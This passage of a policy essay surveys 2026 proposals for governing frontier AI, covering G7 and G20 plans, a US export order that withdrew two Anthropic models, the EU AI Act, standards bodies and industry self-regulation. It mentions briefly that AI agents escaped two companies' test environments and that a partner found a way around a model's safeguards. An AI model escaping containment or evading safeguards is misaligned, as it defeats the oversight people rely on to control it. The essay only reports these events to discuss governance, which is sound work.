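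Britain has chosen a much wider group. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN in September that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek one set of global principles and standards. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) notes that the G20 has 19 member countries plus the European Union and the African Union. The United States and China are both members. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, he presented Britain as an "honest broker", pointing to its alliance with the United States and its work with China, India and Brazil.

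By 30 November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. It would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). On 4 December Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on a Politico report, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

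| Proposal | Who would decide | What would be certified | Sanction | Content rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | A board of leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society; voting rule left open | States | Loss of trade in AI products and inputs | No speech code, though propaganda is among the cross-border harms it lists |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | A network of AI safety institutes | No certificate; audits of models, security and company governance | A pause in development | None; it concerns dangerous models |
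| OpenAI's idea, May 2026 | A US-led body with China as a member; no voting rule reported | Nothing reported | None reported | None reported |
| Évian talks, June 2026 | The United States and other democracies; no voting rule agreed | Nothing agreed; "trusted partners" would qualify for access | Exclusion from frontier models | None reported |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Governments, independent experts and others, led by the United States; no voting rule given | States and the companies in them | Loss of access to advanced systems | None mentioned |
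| Britain's G20 plan for 2027 | G20 members, which normally decide by consensus | Nothing announced; the plan includes independent safety checks | None announced | None among the reported aims |

Hardly any of the proposals explain how members would vote. This matters most for Altman's forum, because "US-led" could mean that the United States chairs the meetings or that it can overrule everyone else, and a government would want to know which before deciding whether to join.

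Britain has announced no penalty for ignoring its compact, so a government that ignored it would apparently lose only some goodwill. The G20 includes more of the countries that matter than the G7 does, but the plan is closer to a smaller version of the UN's Global Dialogue than to a group that ties market access to standards.

Leaving out content rules makes agreement easier, since even the G7 countries differ over hate speech and election falsehoods. But most of the proposals don't mention speech at all, rather than explicitly excluding it, so members could add content rules later. Until they did, Pelham would still have to decide for itself how its model should answer the forbidden political question.

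### Countries outside the room

Countries that don't help write the rules would have to accept them or lose access. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French provider Mistral, warned after the Évian talks that an American company could become unassailable abroad "by owning the standards and enforcing them", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Mensch competes with the American companies, so he has an interest in saying this. But if a provider from France, a G7 member with its own frontier industry, fears having to follow rules set by others, Kenya and Peru have more reason to fear it.

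Supporters can reply that countries outside the group already have to accept rules made by others. A handful of companies and their home governments now decide what a frontier model will refuse and when to release it, and with a published standard other governments could at least see the basis for those decisions. Trager and colleagues would also give states without frontier companies seats on the board. Altman's plan is weaker here because it would admit any country that complied with the rules, but not necessarily give it a vote on them.

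According to the G7 Research Group (2026), the one question Évian left unanswered is whether a framework that excludes China is legitimate. Excluding China also creates a practical problem, because the group's leverage depends on other countries having no good substitute for its models. China is the obvious place to find one, particularly since many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. A country that found the American conditions too strict could use Chinese technology instead, so the group could make its standard only as strict as its customers would accept before switching.

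Including China would close that gap but change the incentives for compliance. A group of democracies might reward compliance by sharing chips and models among its members. The United States is very unlikely to offer China the same reward, so a body like the one OpenAI suggested in May would probably have to rely on a shared fear of accidents and misuse.

### Access as a weapon

A host government could also cut off a country for reasons unrelated to safety. In a trade dispute between the United States and India, for example, Indian hospitals and software companies might find that their certificate was no longer much use. The fear has some basis, since an American order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for part of June 2026. Under the "trusted partners" formula, the United States would decide which conditions were acceptable.

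A formal group might restrain this behaviour. The United States can already restrict exports without consulting anyone. In a forum with published criteria, it would have to explain what the excluded country had done wrong, other members could object, and an independent assessor could contradict it. World trade law also offers a little protection. Trager and colleagues conclude that it would permit the trade bans they propose, as long as governments didn't use them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection of their own industries.

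These restraints are probably weak. Trade law has broad exceptions for national security, and the forum would still depend on American law for its main sanction. Excluded countries might do better to negotiate guarantees before joining, such as a notice period before any cut-off or an appeal to assessors from countries outside the dispute. None of the 2026 proposals is reported to include such guarantees.

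### Companies at the table

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want common standards and would help to write them. Companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so a standard written without them would probably be bad. But they also benefit from rules that they can meet and their competitors can't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that large providers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

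Lehane answers part of this by arguing that American law should impose frontier safety duties only on the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems. An international standard could do the same. That would protect a small company making a legal research tool, but not one trying to become the next frontier provider, which is the competitor established companies have most reason to fear.

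Voting rules could help more. Trager and colleagues describe the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies wood, whose environmental, social and economic members form three chambers with equal voting power. In an AI body built that way, providers could explain why a proposed test was useless but could not pass a standard by themselves.

Wheeler argues in a Brookings article that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. If the standards were purely technical, governments would only appear to be acting. He points out that a common standard would also help the companies, which now have to deal with different rules in different countries.

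The view that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion is right about the most costly duties. A provider that has spent billions on a model will be reluctant to hold it back to meet one, especially if a competitor is about to release something similar. But the view seems too strong for common measurements and incident reports. Companies benefit from warnings about each other's accidents, so many would probably take part without a threat.

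Wheeler also wants the standards to cover competition, including fair access to computing power and audits of how companies treat smaller developers. These may be good policies, but adding them would make a safety agreement harder to reach. The United States might accept a common test for biological risk much sooner than an international rule about how its largest companies treat their competitors.

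Enforcement would still depend on national law, and the governments expected to lead don't yet have much of it. The United States lacks the kind of federal licensing system that Trager and colleagues would require for a certificate. Lehane accepts that the country needs credible standards at home to lead abroad. Britain, by contrast, will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home.

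## The case for leaving the rules to national governments

Any international standard would need national governments to enforce it, so some people conclude that those governments should write the rules too. The main attraction is that voters can hold their own government responsible. Germans who think their government lets chatbots say too much or too little can elect another one. They could not vote out the board of an international AI agency, and they might struggle to find out which country had pushed for a rule they disliked.

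This argument works best for content rules, which mostly affect the people who live under them. If a world body set these rules, any compromise between governments that protect satire and governments that jail satirists would bring some censorship to the countries that protect satire. Under national rules, Pelham, the hypothetical provider, might have to refuse questions about the forbidden political event in one of its four markets, but it could answer them in the other three.

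Many governments are not elected, and letting each government set its own rules leaves people in those countries with whatever their government imposes. An international body probably wouldn't help them much, since the same governments would sit on it.

The case for national safety protocols depends more on learning from mistakes. Nobody knows yet which tests and limits work best for frontier models. If several governments try different rules, they can compare the results, and a bad rule harms one market instead of all of them.

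A legislature can also correct a law faster than 193 governments can amend a treaty. In 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. American policy has moved even faster. Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Some of the tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US government may have learned something or only changed its mind, but a treaty body would have trouble doing either in 17 months.

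### What the United States wants instead

The US government is the most powerful advocate of leaving AI rules to national governments, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, usually speaks for it on the issue. At the Security Council in September 2025, he said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. He warned that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes the tyrannical use of AI more likely. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress.

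No other country took this position at the UN that week, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The position was also new for the United States, which had led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. A later administration could change the policy again.

Kratsios made the argument more fully in New Delhi in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He said AI governance should serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He argued that rules about speculative risks protect established companies from competition and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He also compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks was held back for decades by fear.

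The nuclear comparison is a good reason to worry about too much caution, because people rarely notice the benefits of a technology they never got. It is a weaker argument against global bodies, because where regulation slowed nuclear power, it was mostly national. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear power and does not license reactors.

In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from two companies' test environments that summer, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control did not justify a pause or a new global structure. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's.

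The administration also has a strategic motive. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by CSIS, says that international bodies promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China's influence over them is growing. The administration would rather spread American standards by selling American technology. A country that buys American chips, data centres and models will probably adopt many of the technical standards and working practices that come with them.

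In New Delhi, Kratsios announced loans and other finance for developing countries that import this technology, a programme to fit foreign companies' products into American systems, and an initiative on standards for AI agents. A "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers would help buyers use AI in public services. According to Kratsios, a billion people already use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States.

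Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of this effort. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths, and members sign a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Panama, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department is paying for a pilot project with Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Pax Silica gives its members a stake in American technology, but it doesn't cover how providers test their models.

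Under American policy, then, countries may write their own rules, but the administration hopes they will write them for American products with American standards already built in.

### A national order with worldwide effect

While the Pax Silica summit was meeting, one of the best American models was unavailable everywhere, because of an American order.

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three main parts:

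- Security agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government choose those early partners together.

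The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence. The classified test assesses only cyber capabilities, so Pelham's worrying result on biological weapons would not by itself make its model a covered model.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. It ordered the company to cut off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone worldwide, including Americans (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

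The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help produce a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

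The government made a new legal argument when its letter treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the government didn't yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

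On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Baran (2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed.

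### Licensing without a published test

The episode also affected OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. About two weeks later, the administration approved a general release.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this is licensing. No single step amounts to a licence, in his view, but together the steps let the government decide what a model must achieve, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best models will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. The Center for American Progress leans left,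 but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

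"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to the companies, except that an ordinary licence has published conditions an applicant can meet. The United States has no clear, public process for restricting a model, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out.

This weakens the claim that national rule is accountable, because voters can't judge a rule they can't read. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as part of a style of government that relies on broad presidential discretion. Supporters of national rule could answer that Americans still have remedies. Anthropic's customer went to court, several senators have demanded information, and members of Congress have introduced bills to regulate frontier models. For Americans, these are real advantages over an international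 agency, but a hospital in Kenya that relied on Fable 5 had no representative in Congress.

A national government with power over model releases could also use it to control speech. Conner worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before approving it, though he offers no evidence that they have done so. Because providers usually train one model for everyone, a powerful national government could impose its speech rules on other countries, just as a world body could. An American demand, for example, could change the answers people get in Brazil or Japan.

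### European law and the Brussels effect

The EU's AI Act also applies to companies abroad, but more predictably. Any provider that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

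These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now do the following:

- demand documents from a provider
- examine a model directly, if necessary with access to its source code
- require the provider to reduce a risk
- restrict the model's sale, or order the provider to withdraw it from the EU market
- fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

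The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would be a serious test of these powers, because it is disputed whether the Act covers testing before a model goes on sale. The Commission may be able to make European sales depend on how a company runs its laboratory in California, even though it can't shut that laboratory down.

European law may also change what providers do outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". A company that must follow a strict rule in a large market often follows it everywhere, because running two versions of its business would cost more. No other government has to agree to anything. In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford gives five conditions for it:

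1. The market is too large for companies to abandon.
2. The government has the expertise and power to enforce its rules.
3. It chooses stricter rules than other governments do.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
5. Companies cannot cheaply separate what they do in that market from what they do elsewhere.

The EU clearly meets the first and fourth conditions for AI, since it has about 450 million people who won't move to escape the AI Act. It probably meets the third, although the recent postponement makes its rules look less strict. It is doubtful that the EU meets the second while its regulators depend heavily on companies for information about frontier models.

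The fifth condition is the most interesting, because the answer depends on the duty.

| Duty | Can a provider confine it to Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a particular answer | Yes, by filtering according to the user's location | Small |
| Delay a release | Yes, by launching in other countries first | Small |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Hardly, since the results describe the same model everywhere | Large |
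| Protect a model from theft | No, since one theft could expose everyone | Large |
| Report and repair a serious failure | The report can go to the EU alone, but the repair will usually improve the model for everyone | Moderate |

Companies have shown that they can treat European users separately. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. In 2024 Meta kept its Llama models that process images out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Providers can estimate a user's location fairly well from an internet address, but they usually don't know a user's nationality. Anthropic could not separate its users in June 2026 because the American order depended on nationality.

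For content rules, a weak Brussels effect suits supporters of national rule, since European speech law mostly affects only Europe. For safety, Europe can probably improve Pelham's testing for everybody, but it has much less influence over whether Pelham releases its biologically capable model in the other three markets, the decision that could affect the most people.

### Harm that crosses borders

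Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua. If he is right, trying different national rules and comparing the results is a dangerous way to learn about the worst risks. A country can recover from a rule that makes chatbots refuse too many requests, but a lax rule on biology could help someone start an epidemic that spreads to neighbouring countries.

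The best reply is that a government can stop a danger at its source. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, whose governments already have legal power over the companies that build them. If American officials stopped Pelham from releasing its new model, people in India would be safer without any treaty. The June order showed that a national government can act within hours, far faster than any UN body.

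But this protection depends on the home government's priorities. One of the legal grounds for the June order was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models. Officials were protecting American security, and any benefit to people elsewhere would have been incidental. Another model might mainly endanger people abroad while most of its profit stayed at home.

It also fails for models that anyone can download. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers needed to run it. He thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Restricting chips, an obvious one, can slow down people who run a dangerous model, but they would still have the model.

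National governments could accept this point and still keep the rules at home. Each could promise to ban AI help with biological weapons, then write its own laws and punish its own offenders. That would be an international agreement, but with very little of the centralised control that Kratsios objects to.

### Weaker rules and repeated tests

Governments that compete for AI companies may also weaken their rules to attract them. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom at the Geneva meeting in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Critics could cite the EU's own postponement, which people might see as a sensible correction or as surrender to competitors, and both views could be partly true.

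The race to the bottom is slower than the theory suggests, because a large provider can't easily leave the country where it has its staff, data centres and investors, and if it moved, it would still have to follow the rules of the markets where it sells. American policy became stricter in 2026, under a president who had campaigned against AI regulation.

According to an article on the security site War on the Rocks, each unpredictable restriction pushes foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. If that happens, the administration may soon become less strict for commercial reasons, whatever its tests show. Predictable rules would lose fewer customers than sudden orders, so it may be better to publish the criteria sooner.

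The cost of satisfying many regulators is a separate problem. If the United States, the EU, China and India each require their own biological tests, Pelham may have to do similar work four times. A giant company could easily afford this. Kratsios says the four largest American AI companies plan to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. But a start-up might give up on some of the markets, which would protect established companies from competition. Kratsios blames safety rules for the same harm.

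Governments could solve much of this by accepting each other's tests. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a European regulator could examine its results instead of testing the models again. That would require trust and shared information, so the secrecy of the American framework is a serious obstacle. If the framework does forbid companies to share models with foreign governments, they can't easily check American results, and a company might have to disobey one regulator to satisfy another.

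### Countries without a frontier provider

Leaving the rules to national governments gives the most influence to countries with large markets or leading AI companies. The United Nations reports that in 2025 the foreign minister of Sierra Leone, which has neither, asked the Security Council for a global framework to restrain the handful of states and firms that hold "such immense power over the rest of the world".

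Kratsios answers that a country can gain independence by buying the best technology and controlling it at home. American companies can build large data centres for their customers, he told the New Delhi summit: "They build it; it's yours." This is reasonable for a data centre and for a downloadable model running inside it, but it doesn't work for a model that customers reach over the internet, as Fable 5's users discovered in June. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an Indian newsletter, therefore treats the new American controls as a problem for other countries' independence in AI.

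Small countries still have some choices. They can regulate how their own hospitals and schools use AI, buy from more than one supplier, and pool their markets as EU members have. Panama asked the Security Council for an international regulatory framework in 2025 and joined Pax Silica nine months later. It may well want both, since a supply of chips is useful now and a global framework may never arrive. But neither Pax Silica nor Panama's own laws would give it a say in whether an American or Chinese provider releases a dangerous model.

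## The case for technical standards bodies and industry

Countries that can't agree on a treaty have still agreed on screw threads, shipping containers and the size of bank cards through technical standards bodies. In these bodies, engineers write specifications that stay voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Supporters think AI safety could work the same way. Engineers could agree on how to test and document a model before governments agree on who should be in charge, and governments could then cite the result in their own laws.

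American wiring rules are a good precedent. The National Fire Protection Association, a private non-profit organisation, writes the National Electrical Code. Most states turn it into law, so their legislators never had to work out technical details such as how thick a wire should be.

The four governments that disagree about releasing Pelham's new model might still agree on how many novices to recruit for its biological trial, what to compare them with, how long to give them and how to score their plans. Pelham could then run one trial instead of four, and the governments would at least be arguing about the same result. No government would have to give up any power. Government AI institutes have already tried joint tests on a small scale.

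World trade law also supports this approach. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. But the agreement covers goods, so it is doubtful whether it applies to an online chatbot.

### How countries vote on an AI standard

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. China's body is part of its government, while the American one, ANSI, is a private organisation that also runs the committee's secretariat. Around 40 countries are voting members, including the United States, China and India. Each has one vote, so EU countries together have more than ten times as many votes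 as the United States.

A standard normally goes through these steps:

1. Someone, usually a national body, proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the proposal, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. The experts write a draft in a working group. Many of them work for technology companies.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft until no important group still has a sustained objection. This is what ISO means by consensus, and it doesn't require unanimity.
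4. All of ISO's and IEC's national members can vote on the revised draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.
5. If the experts then make technical changes, the members vote again before publication.

No country has a veto in a technical standards body, which is a big advantage over the Security Council. However, a standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication. The UN's Scientific Panel found that the length of task an AI agent can handle has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, it will grow at least 35-fold in three years.

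The engineers may also have little settled practice to write down. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should. Everyone knew what a good screw looked like before committees standardised screws, but nobody is yet sure what a good test for a dangerous model looks like. A standard written too early could commit companies to a bad test.

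One solution is to start with something less formal. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to work with developers on voluntary best practice that could later inform formal standards, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). An American committee, INCITS, has begun a standard for managing risks specific to frontier AI, including cyber and biological threats. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part. INCITS also organises American participation in SC 42, so its text could become an international proposal, though that would require another round of drafting and voting.

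### A certificate for good management

SC 42's best-known standard for companies is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it describes how an organisation should run itself, not how it should design its products. A company must have a policy on AI, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, and decide what to do about the problems it finds. It must then audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

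An annex to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of the data a system uses. A company can leave out a control if it explains why. Private auditors can certify a company that meets the standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

The standard leaves the most important decision to the company, because each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Pelham could get the same certificate whether it released its model or held it back, as long as it followed its own documented process. Certification therefore doesn't establish that a model is safe to release.

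A company that has to write down its criteria and show them to an auditor will find it harder to change them quietly the week before a launch. Where a standard sets no limit, regulators could supply one. Engineers standardise how to measure noise, for example, and a city council decides how loud a nightclub may be. AI standards could work the same way, but the four governments would still have to choose a limit, and if they chose different ones, Pelham would have the same problem as before.

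### From a standard to European law

The EU has the most developed system for giving technical standards legal effect. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support a law. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the ones for the AI Act. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

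From then on, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. A regulator must overcome that presumption to show that the company has broken the law. The company can use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the Act. Most companies would rather follow the standard, so although it is voluntary, it can become almost compulsory.

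JTC 21's first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers the quality-management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The standard addresses areas such as design checks, testing, data, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It overlaps with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the committee couldn't simply copy that standard, which concerns how an organisation manages its own goals and risks. The Act, by contrast, protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

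EN 18286 would not help Pelham much with its release decision, because the duties for general-purpose models are in a different part of the Act. Providers of those models have mainly used a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The European experience also shows that late standards can delay a law that depends on them. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date, and EN 18286 did not go out for public comment until that October. The same month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let delayed drafts skip a final vote if they had received enough support in the earlier one. The change still came too late for the high-risk duties to take effect on their original date.

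### Answering the same questions in public

Companies can also make themselves easier to compare without agreeing on common requirements. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about their practices, including how they identify risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-made content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

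Twenty organisations had reported by the time the OECD published its first analysis in September 2025. They included leading American providers such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but twenty is a small number for a framework open to developers anywhere. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, around a meeting of its digital ministers. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later didn't mention the process.

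Companies' reports to the OECD help a regulator with few staff quickly see which companies pay outsiders to attack their models. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and a company with an embarrassing answer can decline to report. The framework probably makes it easier to compare careful companies but does less to change how careless ones behave.

### Who fills the committees

Standards bodies are open to pressure from anyone who can afford to send people. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote at its annual meeting. The plastic makers lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law.

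AI committees have the same weakness. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a large provider can pay several employees to attend while a consumer group may struggle to send one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is about who writes them. Gomez competes with those laboratories, but the steel makers' victory suggests his worry is reasonable.

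States can try to dominate too. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to figures from its market regulator reported in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). That total doesn't by itself show that Beijing will write the world's safety rules, because 49 of the standards are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the other 29 include subjects like data governance and human-computer interaction. Leading a project also doesn't give China control over the outcome, since a Chinese draft in SC 42 needs the same two-thirds majority as any other.

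The country that writes the first draft still has an advantage, since others have to argue for changes. China's regulator also says China has developed a guideline on generative AI risks with several other countries, covering deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. The guideline is closer to safety protocols than smart water meters are, and it could also affect content rules. Governments that dislike a Chinese draft would do better to send their own experts than to complain about the number of Chinese drafts.

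*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes drawing those experts from government institutes, which employ people who can test frontier models but don't work for the companies that sell them. The paper considers letting a group of mostly allied countries lead, adding China to that group, or opening the work to everyone. Governments face much the same choices over a treaty, so moving the discussion to engineers doesn't entirely avoid the diplomacy.

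### A self-regulator without a supervisor

The largest American providers want their own body that moves faster than ISO. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for one in July 2026 and hoped to have it working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by American brokers and polices them under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of market access.

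The Trump administration was considering something similar that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

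Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to set up an AI safety standards body without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

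According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's report, the planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and decide who is qualified to audit them. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, which a US government centre already does. They did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

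| | FINRA | The planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join | Three founding companies; no law requires anyone to join |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them | No outside approval planned |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans, which the SEC can review | None announced |

FINRA's penalties work because an expelled broker can't keep doing business. An AI company that left the planned authority could keep selling its models, although it might lose some customers or find insurance more expensive. The comparison with FINRA therefore makes the authority look somewhat stronger than it would be. Hassabis's original plan, with federal oversight and possible control of market access, would have been much closer to FINRA.

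Even a state-backed self-regulator can fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, a committee that FINRA had appointed found that FINRA's staff had missed several chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud.

ARI, an American advocacy group, goes further than Wheeler. It wants standards to be mandatory and government to have the final say over them. In the meantime, a voluntary body could still set qualifications for auditors, which a government could adopt later.

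A wider group of companies made similar promises at the White House on 29 September. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they committed to four layers of control: monitoring models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Zuckerberg took part this time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The administration was considering whether to turn the promises into law.

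Like ISO/IEC 42001, the accord mostly covers who checks whom. None of the four layers specifies a result that would require Pelham to hold back its model. Companies have kept signing such documents. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others had agreed to ten principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles.

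### When safety rules look like a cartel

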